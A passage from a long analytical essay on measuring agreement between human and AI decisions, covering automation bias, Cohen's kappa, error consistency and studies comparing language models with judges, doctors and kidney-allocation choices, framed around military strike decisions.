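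Most people in this experiment kept their own answer when the machine gave a wrong one, but commanders may not do the same with a system they have learned to trust. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In this experiment, participants who checked the pictures could see that the adviser was often wrong. A commander deciding whether a launcher is worth three lives also has no equivalent of the picture the cadets could check.

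### Keeping the two judgements separate

If a commander sees the machine's answer before deciding, agreement between the two is weak evidence that they judge alike. A commander who approves every recommendation would agree perfectly with a good model, a bad model or random recommendations. Even people who resist advice agree with it more often than they would have if they had decided alone.

Figures from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) show how large this effect can be. The paper reanalysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no decisions about matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The person and the AI initially disagreed in about 34 per cent of cases, made up of 21 per cent in which the AI was right and 13 per cent in which the person was. When they disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and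 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Advice would therefore have raised agreement from 66 per cent to about 76 per cent, without making their independent judgements any more alike. To find out whether a commander and a model judge alike, researchers need to record the commander's answer before the commander sees the model's.

Separate judgements can also lead to better decisions. Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, without having seen the AI's answer. The accuracy of a person who receives advice is:

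Accuracy with advice = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − H) × A × T

H is the person's accuracy without help, and A is the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, T is how often the person takes the AI's advice if the AI is right, and F is how often the person takes it if the AI is wrong. The first term covers cases that both get right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects bad advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts good advice.

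Suppose an officer identifies 70 per cent of aircraft correctly and an AI identifies 80 per cent. Using the average rates from the data, T is 0.34 and F is 0.20. For the separate procedure, the second officer is also right 70 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the results would be:

| First answers | Aircraft | Correct after advice | Correct after a second officer decides disagreements |
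|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Officer right, AI wrong | 140 | 112 | 98 |
| Officer wrong, AI right | 240 | 82 | 168 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 754 | 826 |

The advised officer does better than an officer alone but worse than the AI alone, which would get 800 right. The officer rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice but accepts only 34 per cent of correct advice. To match the separate procedure, the officer would have to accept 64 per cent of correct advice while still rejecting 80 per cent of wrong advice.

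The last column is too optimistic, because it assumes that people and AI make unrelated mistakes. In the data, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but rejected it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, the separate procedure would get about 796 aircraft right. That is still 42 more than with advice, or 4.2 percentage points, close to the average gain of 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues found. The separate procedure did better in all ten sets of data, though by as little as 0.2 points in one.

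The procedure did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong, but it did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. An enemy could exploit this weakness with a decoy that fools both people and machines. The procedure also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the program 87 per cent, so they would have done better to take more of its advice. Advice can also work better than the procedure when people are more accurate than the AI, but only if they reject most of it and recognise the rare cases where the AI is right and they are wrong.

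Asking for second opinions adds work, and the procedure needed one in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues also formed their teams by combining answers that people had given separately, so nobody has yet shown that the gain would hold under the pressure of a real operation. Officers would still make their own decisions, which is an advantage for the army and may help with Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's concern about lost judgement.

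For the rocket launcher, the procedure suits the factual questions best. An analyst and a model could separately estimate how many people are in the nearby houses, and a second analyst could settle any large disagreement. The procedure is harder to justify for the decision to strike. If the commander chose to hold fire but the model and a second officer favoured striking, the strike would go ahead. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, so wrongly killing three civilians counts the same as wrongly sparing a launcher. An army that considers killing the civilians worse could order a strike only when the commander and the model both favour it, but it could not use a forecast to decide whether to adopt that rule.

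## How agreement between people and machines is measured

The four views differ on which kind of agreement matters and whether any agreement would justify replacing people with machines. The permissive view requires people and machines to reach the same verdicts, while sceptics about competence care more about whether they weigh the facts alike. Goldfarb and Lindsay's view would face a problem if engineers could fit a machine to one person's values, because the machine could then predict the judgement they leave to people. Those who think moral commitment is irreplaceable say no match would be enough, whatever the data show.

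Researchers can test the first three, but the same answers from a machine can look almost identical to a person's or barely related to them, depending on how researchers measure agreement.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which the two verdicts match. Suppose an officer and a machine read the same 100 strike briefs. Each approves 90 strikes, and they agree on 90 cases:

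| | Machine approves | Machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves | 85 | 5 |
| Officer refuses | 5 | 5 |

The machine agreed with the officer on 90 of the 100 strikes, but a system that approved every strike would have agreed just as often. Of the ten strikes that the officer refused, the machine refused only five.

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

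κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept its usual rate of approval but decided independently. Here both would approve 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the strikes and both would refuse 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 82 per cent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the officer and the machine had agreed on 82 cases, kappa would have been 0. The rubber stamp also gets 0, because its actual agreement and chance agreement with the officer are both 90 per cent.

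In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a way to interpret kappa. When both deciders approve at the same rate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it picked the rest at random at that rate. So the machine matches the officer as well as a device that copied the officer's verdict on 44 of 100 briefs and decided the other 56 at random, with a 90% chance of approving each.

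Percentage agreement is often high when kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only moderate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language models with human experts at choosing the better of two answers. On one widely used test, the best models matched the experts about 85 per cent of the time, with kappas of around 0.5. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the percentages leave out cases that the experts called a tie.

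Agreement of 82 per cent can be good when chance agreement is low. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), three management experts classified 15 business decisions. Pairs of experts agreed 82.2 per cent of the time on average, and a version of kappa for several raters was 0.73. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 34 per cent, roughly what three equally common categories would produce.

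### When one verdict is rare

If the officer and the machine had each approved half of the strikes and still agreed on 90 cases, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.44. Kappa can even be negative when two sets of ratings are nearly the same, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts the reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement.

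Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports percentage agreement and two alternatives to kappa, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) and Gwet's AC1, both of which stay high when one category dominates. For the officer and the machine, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88. But the rubber stamp would score 0.80 and 0.89, so by these measures it would match the officer at least as well as the machine does. That may be harmless when the rare category is unimportant, but these measures are wrong for the strike case because the rare verdict, which barely affects them, is the one that spares people's lives.

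Kappa is imprecise here because it depends on a few refusals. The usual formula for large samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.15 to 0.73 around the kappa of 0.44, which covers anything from a poor match to a good one. The table of counts is the most useful thing a researcher can publish, because anyone can use it to calculate every other figure and see what happened to the ten refusals.

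### Failing on the same cases

When a task has a right answer, researchers can also check whether a person and a machine make mistakes on the same cases. The two can be equally accurate and still get different cases wrong. Lay people and COMPAS, for example, were about equally accurate but often disagreed.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency. They mark every answer right or wrong and calculate kappa from the marks. Suppose an officer and a machine each identify 80 of 100 aircraft correctly. By chance, they would both be right about 64 aircraft and both wrong about 4, so their marks would match on 68. If they miss the same 20 aircraft, error consistency is 1. If they miss no aircraft in common, their marks match on only 60, and error consistency is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or −0.25.

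Two deciders that use the same method should make similar mistakes, so a score near zero is evidence that their methods differ. A high score is weaker evidence that their methods are the same, because different methods can give the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that go through different steps but always produce the same list. Almost any method will also fail on a photograph that is too dark to make out.

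Error consistency compares only whether each answer was right or wrong, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a machine calls it a clock, the two count as matching. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses misclassification agreement, which measures how often both gave the same wrong answer in the cases they both got wrong.

The critique by Klein and colleagues concerns accuracy and sample size. Error consistency can't be high when one decider is much more accurate than the other. Suppose the officer identifies 70 per cent of aircraft correctly and the machine 95 per cent. Even if the officer also missed every aircraft that the machine missed, they would be both right or both wrong on only 75 per cent of aircraft. Chance alone would produce 68 per cent, so the score could not exceed 0.22. If the machine were always right, the score would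 be 0 however good the officer was. A low score may therefore mean only that the machine is more accurate.

The scores are also very uncertain. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known earlier study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials on tasks where accuracy is around 75 per cent. When they reanalysed that study, which had ranked 52 vision models by their likeness to people, they could not distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. The reanalysis still supported the broader finding that people's mistakes resembled other people's more than they resembled any machine's.

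### More accurate and less like people

A machine's decisions can become more like people's as its accuracy falls. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested a vision model on distorted pictures of everyday objects that people had seen for a fifth of a second each. The model identified 78 per cent of them correctly, and its error consistency with people was 0.28. When the researchers blurred the pictures before giving them to the model, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent, the same as people's, and its error consistency with them rose to 0.37. Error consistency between one person and another averaged 0.43.

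According to the researchers, human vision loses fine detail in so brief a glimpse, and blurring removes roughly the same detail. The person and the model were given the same picture, but the model received detail from the image file that the person's vision had lost. The bail problem was the reverse, because the judge had extra information from the courtroom.

The effect is partly arithmetic, because error consistency has to fall towards zero as a machine's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. But the researchers also think there is a real trade-off, since a machine that sees better than people must be using features that people don't. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LAION-C*, using a different set of distorted pictures. The best vision models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, while error consistency between models and people stayed between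 0 and 0.4.

A machine can, however, be more accurate than people and still make similar mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of those made mistakes as consistent with people's as people's were with one another. One of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest score. Despite the paper's title, accuracy and error consistency had a weak positive correlation (0.38) across all the models. The test used only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend.

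For someone deciding whether to replace a person with a machine, accuracy should usually matter more than agreement with human decisions. Agreement is still useful because a commander who knows which aircraft people tend to confuse can guard against those mistakes, but may be unprepared for a machine that confuses different ones.

### The human ceiling

A kappa of 0.3 between a person and a machine could be poor or excellent, depending on how much people agree with one another on the same task. Xu and colleagues argue that scores for machines mean little without this level of human agreement, called the human ceiling.

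Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with a standard vision model, ResNet-50, on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency, which has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.068 between the model and people and 0.331 between one person and another. A model would therefore need to score only 0.331 to resemble people as much as they resembled each other, and ResNet-50 reached about a fifth of that. A second model, designed to work like a primate's visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

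A machine can exceed the ceiling. For the pictures in their study, Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency with people was 0.674, above the human average of 0.43. A machine that made only the mistakes most people make would match each person better than another person would, because each person also makes some mistakes that most others don't.

The ceiling also depends on how finely researchers divide up the answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people label the verdict in language models' free-form advice on everyday disputes. The two readers' kappa was 0.57 with five possible verdicts, and it rose to 0.76 when the researchers merged the labels into two, based on whether the reply blamed the narrator. A machine that scored 0.57 would therefore match the human ceiling with five verdicts but fall well short of it with two.

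Reaching the ceiling means little if people disagree for a bad reason. Commanders might disagree about strikes because they are tired, because the cases are hard, or because some commanders ignore civilians. Each of these would lower the ceiling, and in the last case a machine that also ignored civilians might reach it.

### Averages and individuals

When people give ratings instead of verdicts, a study may report how closely a machine's ratings correlate with the average person's. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Suppose an officer rates three strikes at 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and a machine rates them at 10, 30 and 50. The correlation is a perfect 1, but an army that launched every strike rated above 55 would launch two using the officer's ratings and none using the machine's. Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation as a measure of agreement,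 citing earlier statistical work.

Comparing a machine with the average of many people's ratings can also greatly overstate how well it could stand in for any one of them, even when the reported correlation is accurate. Suppose 25 commanders rate a large number of strikes. Half of the variation in each commander's ratings comes from an outlook they all share, and the other half is particular to that commander. Any two commanders' ratings would then correlate at 0.5. A machine that reproduced the shared outlook exactly would correlate at 0.71 with each commander but at 0.98 with the average of all 25, because the differences between commanders mostly cancel out in the average.

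Whether averaging is a problem depends on why people differ. Goldberg's clinicians differed partly because of random error, and their average judgment was better than the typical clinician's. But if commanders differ because one cares more about a hospital and another more about the soldiers under fire, averaging removes the information a machine would need to decide as a particular commander would. If half of the commanders would always destroy the launcher and half would always spare the civilians, a machine that rated the strike at 50 would match the average perfectly but every commander badly. In a related problem, averaging a model's moral rankings produced rankings that appeared in none of its individual sets of answers.

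People can differ a lot even on simple tasks. In the silhouette study, error consistency between two people averaged 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A machine that reached the average could still be a poor match for the person it would replace, so it is better to compare the machine with that person. The upper limit for their agreement is how often the person gives the same verdict when shown the same brief again a few weeks later.

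### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Because a language model may answer differently each time, running it many times measures how often it gives each answer, but not how often people would. Suppose 70 per cent of an army's officers would approve a certain strike, while a model outputs "strike" in half of its runs. After 1,000 runs, researchers would know the model's rate to within about three percentage points, but if they used it to estimate the officers' rate, they would still be wrong by 20 points. More runs would not reduce that error, whereas asking more officers would bring the estimate closer to 70.

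Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put a number on this. They gave 16 models a description of a population and a survey question, and asked each to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate:

Worth in respondents = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's squared error, both averaged over many questions. If a model estimates that 60 per cent of officers would approve the strike when the true figure is 70, V is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, and G is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. A model that did this well on average would be as accurate as a random sample of V/G, or 21, officers.

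On 961 questions from established surveys, each model was worth between 6 and 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. Averaging two runs of the same model raised that number by only 1 to 3 per cent, and all 16 models together were worth only 25 people. The models tended to make the same errors. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second best missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. So if three AI systems all recommend a strike, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of three officers who reached the same view separately.

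The figures vary by population and may overstate how well the models match people. The best model was worth only 13 to 17 people on surveys covering Africa, Latin America and other populations that are less well represented online. It was worth 345 on one long-running American survey, probably because its training data included some of the published results. On polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people.

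Information about real people helped much more than adding models. On a set of weekly American polls, adding 12 other models to Claude Fable 5.2 helped as much as adding 1.5 people, while showing Claude the real results of three other questions from the same poll helped as much as adding 7. An army trying to predict its officers' decisions would do better to ask a few of them than to buy another model.

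Repeated runs show whether a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found two models that almost always repeated their verdicts, even though the verdicts depended heavily on the order of the two answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69 per cent of the time, although every answer appeared in both positions. Likewise, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated a prompt, but the verdicts of their four models under different prompt formats agreed with a kappa of only 0.55.

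### Tasks with and without a right answer

The strike brief contains both kinds of task. The questions of whether the missile would destroy the launcher and how many people would die have right answers, at least for strikes that go ahead. Researchers can score the officer and the machine for accuracy on these questions and use error consistency to see whether they make mistakes on the same briefs. They should measure accuracy first, because agreeing with a person who is often wrong doesn't show that the machine is reliable.

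The decision whether to strike has no known correct answer, so researchers can't calculate accuracy or error consistency for it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make a similar point about everyday disputes. When a change in wording changes a model's moral verdict, researchers can't dismiss this as ordinary error around a correct answer, because they don't have one. They can still calculate kappa from the verdicts, provided they also report the table of counts and how much people agree with one another. For a whole group of officers, they can compare the share who would approve each strike with the share the model predicts, as Bang and colleagues do. Neither method shows why two verdicts match. To find out, researchers have to vary the facts, for example in conjoint experiments.

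One shortcut is to treat the majority verdict as the right answer and score everyone against it, which makes every measure usable again. Any departure from the majority then counts as an error, including an officer's refusal of a strike that most colleagues would approve. A machine that copies the majority's worst decision is scored as correct.

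## Whether judges, clinicians and language models reach the same verdicts

Researchers have given language models the same cases as federal judges, cancer specialists and emergency doctors. These professionals apply general rules to particular people, and often nobody can find out afterwards whether they decided well.

### A war-crimes appeal

In the 1990s General Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, supported a Bosnian Serb force that was attacking Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding the force's crimes. The tribunal's appeals chamber later overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

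Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, turned this case into an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to affirm or reverse a fictitious defendant's conviction. Some received an appeals chamber precedent that favoured affirming, because it held that aiding a crime does not require specific direction. The others received a precedent that held the opposite. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

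The judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction much more often than the sympathetic one's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. (They released a first draft of the paper in January 2025.) The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

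| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The only large gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the top row, where GPT-4o always affirmed and most judges reversed. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applied the legal rules and ignored everything else. They call the judges realists because the judges also responded to something outside the law. But GPT-4o did not apply the rules consistently. It affirmed 76 per cent of the time even when the precedent favoured reversing, and the students followed that precedent more often. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards affirming, which is what appeal courts do in most real cases.

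Each judge decided only one version, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have agreed with a particular judge. At the rates in the table, a randomly chosen judge and a random run of GPT-4o would agree about 68 per cent of the time, fairly close to the rate of about 76 per cent for two judges. But only about eight judges decided each version, so one judge changing sides could move a rate by more than ten points. The small sample may also explain why judges affirmed the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured reversing it. The weak effect of precedent is better established. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges in seven countries, which could barely detect any effect.

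GPT-4o did not have quite the same information as the judges. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The judges had only 55 minutes, so they can't have read the whole judgment either. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the cues to the defendant's character, but by their own account those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

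### Attempts to make GPT-4o decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges by changing its instructions. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so its forecast barely changed with the facts.

They also told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, as real judges often do. This cut the average gap between its affirmance rates and the judges' from 21 points to 18, the smallest that any prompt achieved. The gap shrank because the precedent no longer had an effect on GPT-4o's verdicts. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on them, although it seemed to drive the judges' verdicts.

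In another attempt, Posner and Saran used a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the case of cave explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. Asked about the sympathetic man's conviction, GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would affirm it, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when told to adopt each philosophy itself, GPT-4o affirmed every time. As a legal realist, it reached the same verdict as it had as a formalist, but gave policy reasons for it.

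The researchers report one partial success, which came when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The defendant's character then affected its answers, and they write that it "acted more like a human judge". But as they describe it, GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man, whereas the judges were more likely to affirm the conviction of the unsympathetic one.

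### Which state's law applies

American judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute. It came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which had tested it on 61 federal judges.

A woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time limited recovery to $250,000. The accident happened in one state, and both friends lived in the other.

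Where the woman sues determines which state's law applies. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. Lawyers call the Wyoming test a rule and the vaguer South Dakota test a standard. The experiment also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

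The judges had 50 minutes, and 32 of the 61 (52 per cent) gave the answer the experimenters considered legally correct. Ten of the 13 judges under the rule gave it, as did 22 of the 48 under the standard. GPT-5 gave that answer in all 200 runs. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic friend.

This was closer to a true same-information comparison, because GPT-5 received every document in full. It always gave the same answer to the same version, so its verdict can be compared with each judge's. GPT-5 agreed with 32 of the 61 judges, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.02, which is almost exactly chance. Kappa was about 0.5 for the 13 judges under the rule and slightly below zero for the 48 under the standard.

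The judges chose Nebraska law 70 per cent of the time when the law pointed to Nebraska, and 68 per cent of the time when it pointed to Kansas. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought the Kansas cap unjust and wanted the injured woman to receive full compensation. The sample is too small to confirm this, but two judges departed from the Wyoming rule to avoid Kansas law, and both cited a public policy exception.

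### A judge's error or a judge's skill

The war-crimes study shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom", according to a *Washington Post* column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The answer affects whether AI should replace judges. A machine that never departs from the rule is an improvement if judges' departures are errors, but if those departures are a skill, the machine lacks something that people should want in a judge.

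Many of the departures in the accident case were plainly errors. Of the 26 judges who departed from the South Dakota standard, 14 wrote that the two friends lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. A mistake like this could cost the woman $500,000.

Other departures are easier to defend. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it also counts the place of the injury and the place where the driver acted. One judge who chose Kansas noted that the friends had rented the car there and the woman had been treated there. The judge called the argument from their shared home state "trivial in view of the number of Kansas contacts". That looks like judgement, even if other judges would disagree. The judges who disliked the cap took part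 in 2017 and 2018, and they were not alone in objecting to it. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutional in 2019.

Posner and Saran argue that judges who bend a harsh rule can prevent absurd results and keep the public's confidence. This is a good defence of judges who do it openly, as the Kansas court did. It works less well for the war-crimes case, where no judge's written reasons mentioned the defendant's character. One could argue that a man's remorse is some evidence of what he had intended, but none of the judges argued this. A defendant can't answer a reason the judge left unstated, and a higher court can't correct it.

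They think GPT-4o is the worse judge mainly because it decided like a law student. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may be much worse than judges at running a trial or questioning a witness and still be better at applying one precedent to a written appeal in under an hour.

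Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, discussed the war-crimes study with the law professor Rapoport in their 2025 article. Norton said that if the law compelled her to create a bad precedent, she would "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote saying that she disliked the result or a plea to the higher court to reconsider. Her answer is formalist, but the judges in the war-crimes experiment also wrote as though only legal considerations counted, so judges' accounts of their work can't establish how they decide cases.

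Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that call for applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. An army with a fixed limit on civilian deaths would face the same choice about whether to let AI apply it. A model like GPT-5 would probably apply the limit every time, even when the civilians are medics. Commanders might make an exception for the medics, but some would also misread the brief.

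### Who should get the kidney

The law at least suggested an answer in the two court cases. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied a choice on which people have no agreed rule. Two patients need the same donated kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the illness. The researchers put cases like this to 12 language models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, and ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study.

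People and models gave almost the same average rating for patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 respectively on a five-point scale.

People and language models disagreed about who should get the kidney in a related set of cases, in which patient B had since given up the harmful behaviour. Among people, 67.6 per cent gave it to patient A, 3.2 per cent gave it to patient B, and the remaining 29 per cent or so wanted to decide at random. Most models recommended deciding at random nearly every time. Models gave the kidney to patient A in only 9.4 per cent of answers with extended reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it.

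The models also rated it unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with people's 3.9, which suggests they were not choosing the lottery just to avoid a controversial question. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no difference. But the preference depends on the case. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, models rarely chose to flip a coin between patients. Hosseini and colleagues think the models preferred the lottery here because the two patients were otherwise alike.

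There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to patient A almost every time. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people overall, but it gave the kidney to patient B in about a fifth of cases, which people hardly ever did.

Extended reasoning brought the models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but not their decisions about who should get the kidney. It raised the ratings in five of the seven models tested with and without it, mainly for the illness itself and for missing out on the transplant. Without extended reasoning, models had tended to rate these lower than people did. Two models' ratings, those of Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, rose by more than 0.7 points on average. The models still usually chose the lottery, and if anything did so more often with extended reasoning.

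When a model rated patient B highly responsible but still chose the lottery, it usually wrote that B was responsible but that fairness was a reason to set this aside. This written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict, but it is consistent with the models' unfairness ratings.

The models' ratings of responsibility also fell sharply if patient B had no easy access to information about the risks, while people's ratings barely changed. Without extended reasoning, the models gave the kidney to patient A in 37.4 per cent of answers when patient B had known the risks, but in only 12.6 per cent when patient B had neither known them nor had easy access to the information.

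Hosseini and colleagues worry that a doctor who sees the model agree about responsibility will also expect it to agree about who should get the kidney. A test of moral judgement limited to responsibility would have shown nearly perfect agreement, without revealing the disagreement about who gets the transplant. Hosseini and colleagues do not say that the people were right, and there is no consensus that hospitals should count patients' behaviour against them.

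### Cancer treatment and emergency triage

Verdicts agree more often in routine medicine, where guidelines settle many cases. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's treatment choices for 100 cancer patients with those of a specialist tumour board at a hospital in Van, Turkey. The paper's table of decisions shows that the model and the board chose the same kind of treatment for 84 patients, when chance alone would have produced about 32 matches. The paper reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.764, but also misreads this as "76.4%" agreement.

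Ten of the 16 disagreements were about whether to operate at once or to give another treatment first, usually to shrink the tumour. In eight of these, GPT-4o recommended surgery and the board wanted the other treatment first. One of these eight patients had pancreatic cancer that the board considered inoperable because the tumour had invaded blood vessels.

GPT-4o had only part of the board's information. A doctor who had not attended the meeting compiled each patient's history, test results and scan reports for it. The specialists looked at the scans themselves and discussed them. In some cases they also considered whether the patient was likely to keep to the treatment and how it would affect the patient's quality of life. The sample file in the paper has no entry for either. Dogan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT handles patients' individual circumstances poorly, but their study can't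 show whether the cause was poor judgement or missing information.

*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with emergency physicians at a hospital in Riyadh, but the two did not have the same information. The physicians saw each patient and assigned a level of urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5. A research assistant then recorded the patient's age, symptoms, vital signs and other details, and gave ChatGPT only a short description based on them. ChatGPT and the physicians chose the same level 85.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.780) and never differed by more than one level. This high agreement suggests that the written details included most of the information the physicians had used. However, the assistant recorded them after the physician had examined the patient, and may have recorded what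 the physician thought important.

Senior consultants then judged 21 cases without knowing either answer. They agreed with ChatGPT in only 42.9 per cent of them, but the researchers had picked these cases because the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, so at most one of the two could be right. The paper's tables imply that 20 were real disagreements and that everyone agreed on the remaining one. Of those 20, the consultants sided with the physician in 12 and with ChatGPT in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No consultant checked the other 118 cases on which the physicians and ChatGPT agreed, so any mistakes they shared there went unnoticed.

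Neither study had a second board or a second physician decide the full set of cases, so nobody knows what kappa two boards or two physicians would reach on them. The studies also lack patient outcomes, so they can't show whether the doctors or the models chose better.

### Whether more capable models come closer to people

Both clinical studies tested a single model that is now old, so they can't show whether newer ones agree more with doctors. Posner and Saran repeated their judge experiments with other models, which allows that comparison for judges. In the war-crimes case, GPT-4o's affirmance rates differed from the judges' by 21 points on average. For Google's more advanced Gemini 3 Pro, which read every document in full, the difference was 58 to 60 points, depending on the temperature setting. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ from the judges by 58 points, so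 Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time. It also differed from the students by 33 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o.

In the accident case, the share of legally expected answers rose with the models' general ability, though not perfectly:

| Decider | Gave the legally expected answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
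| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
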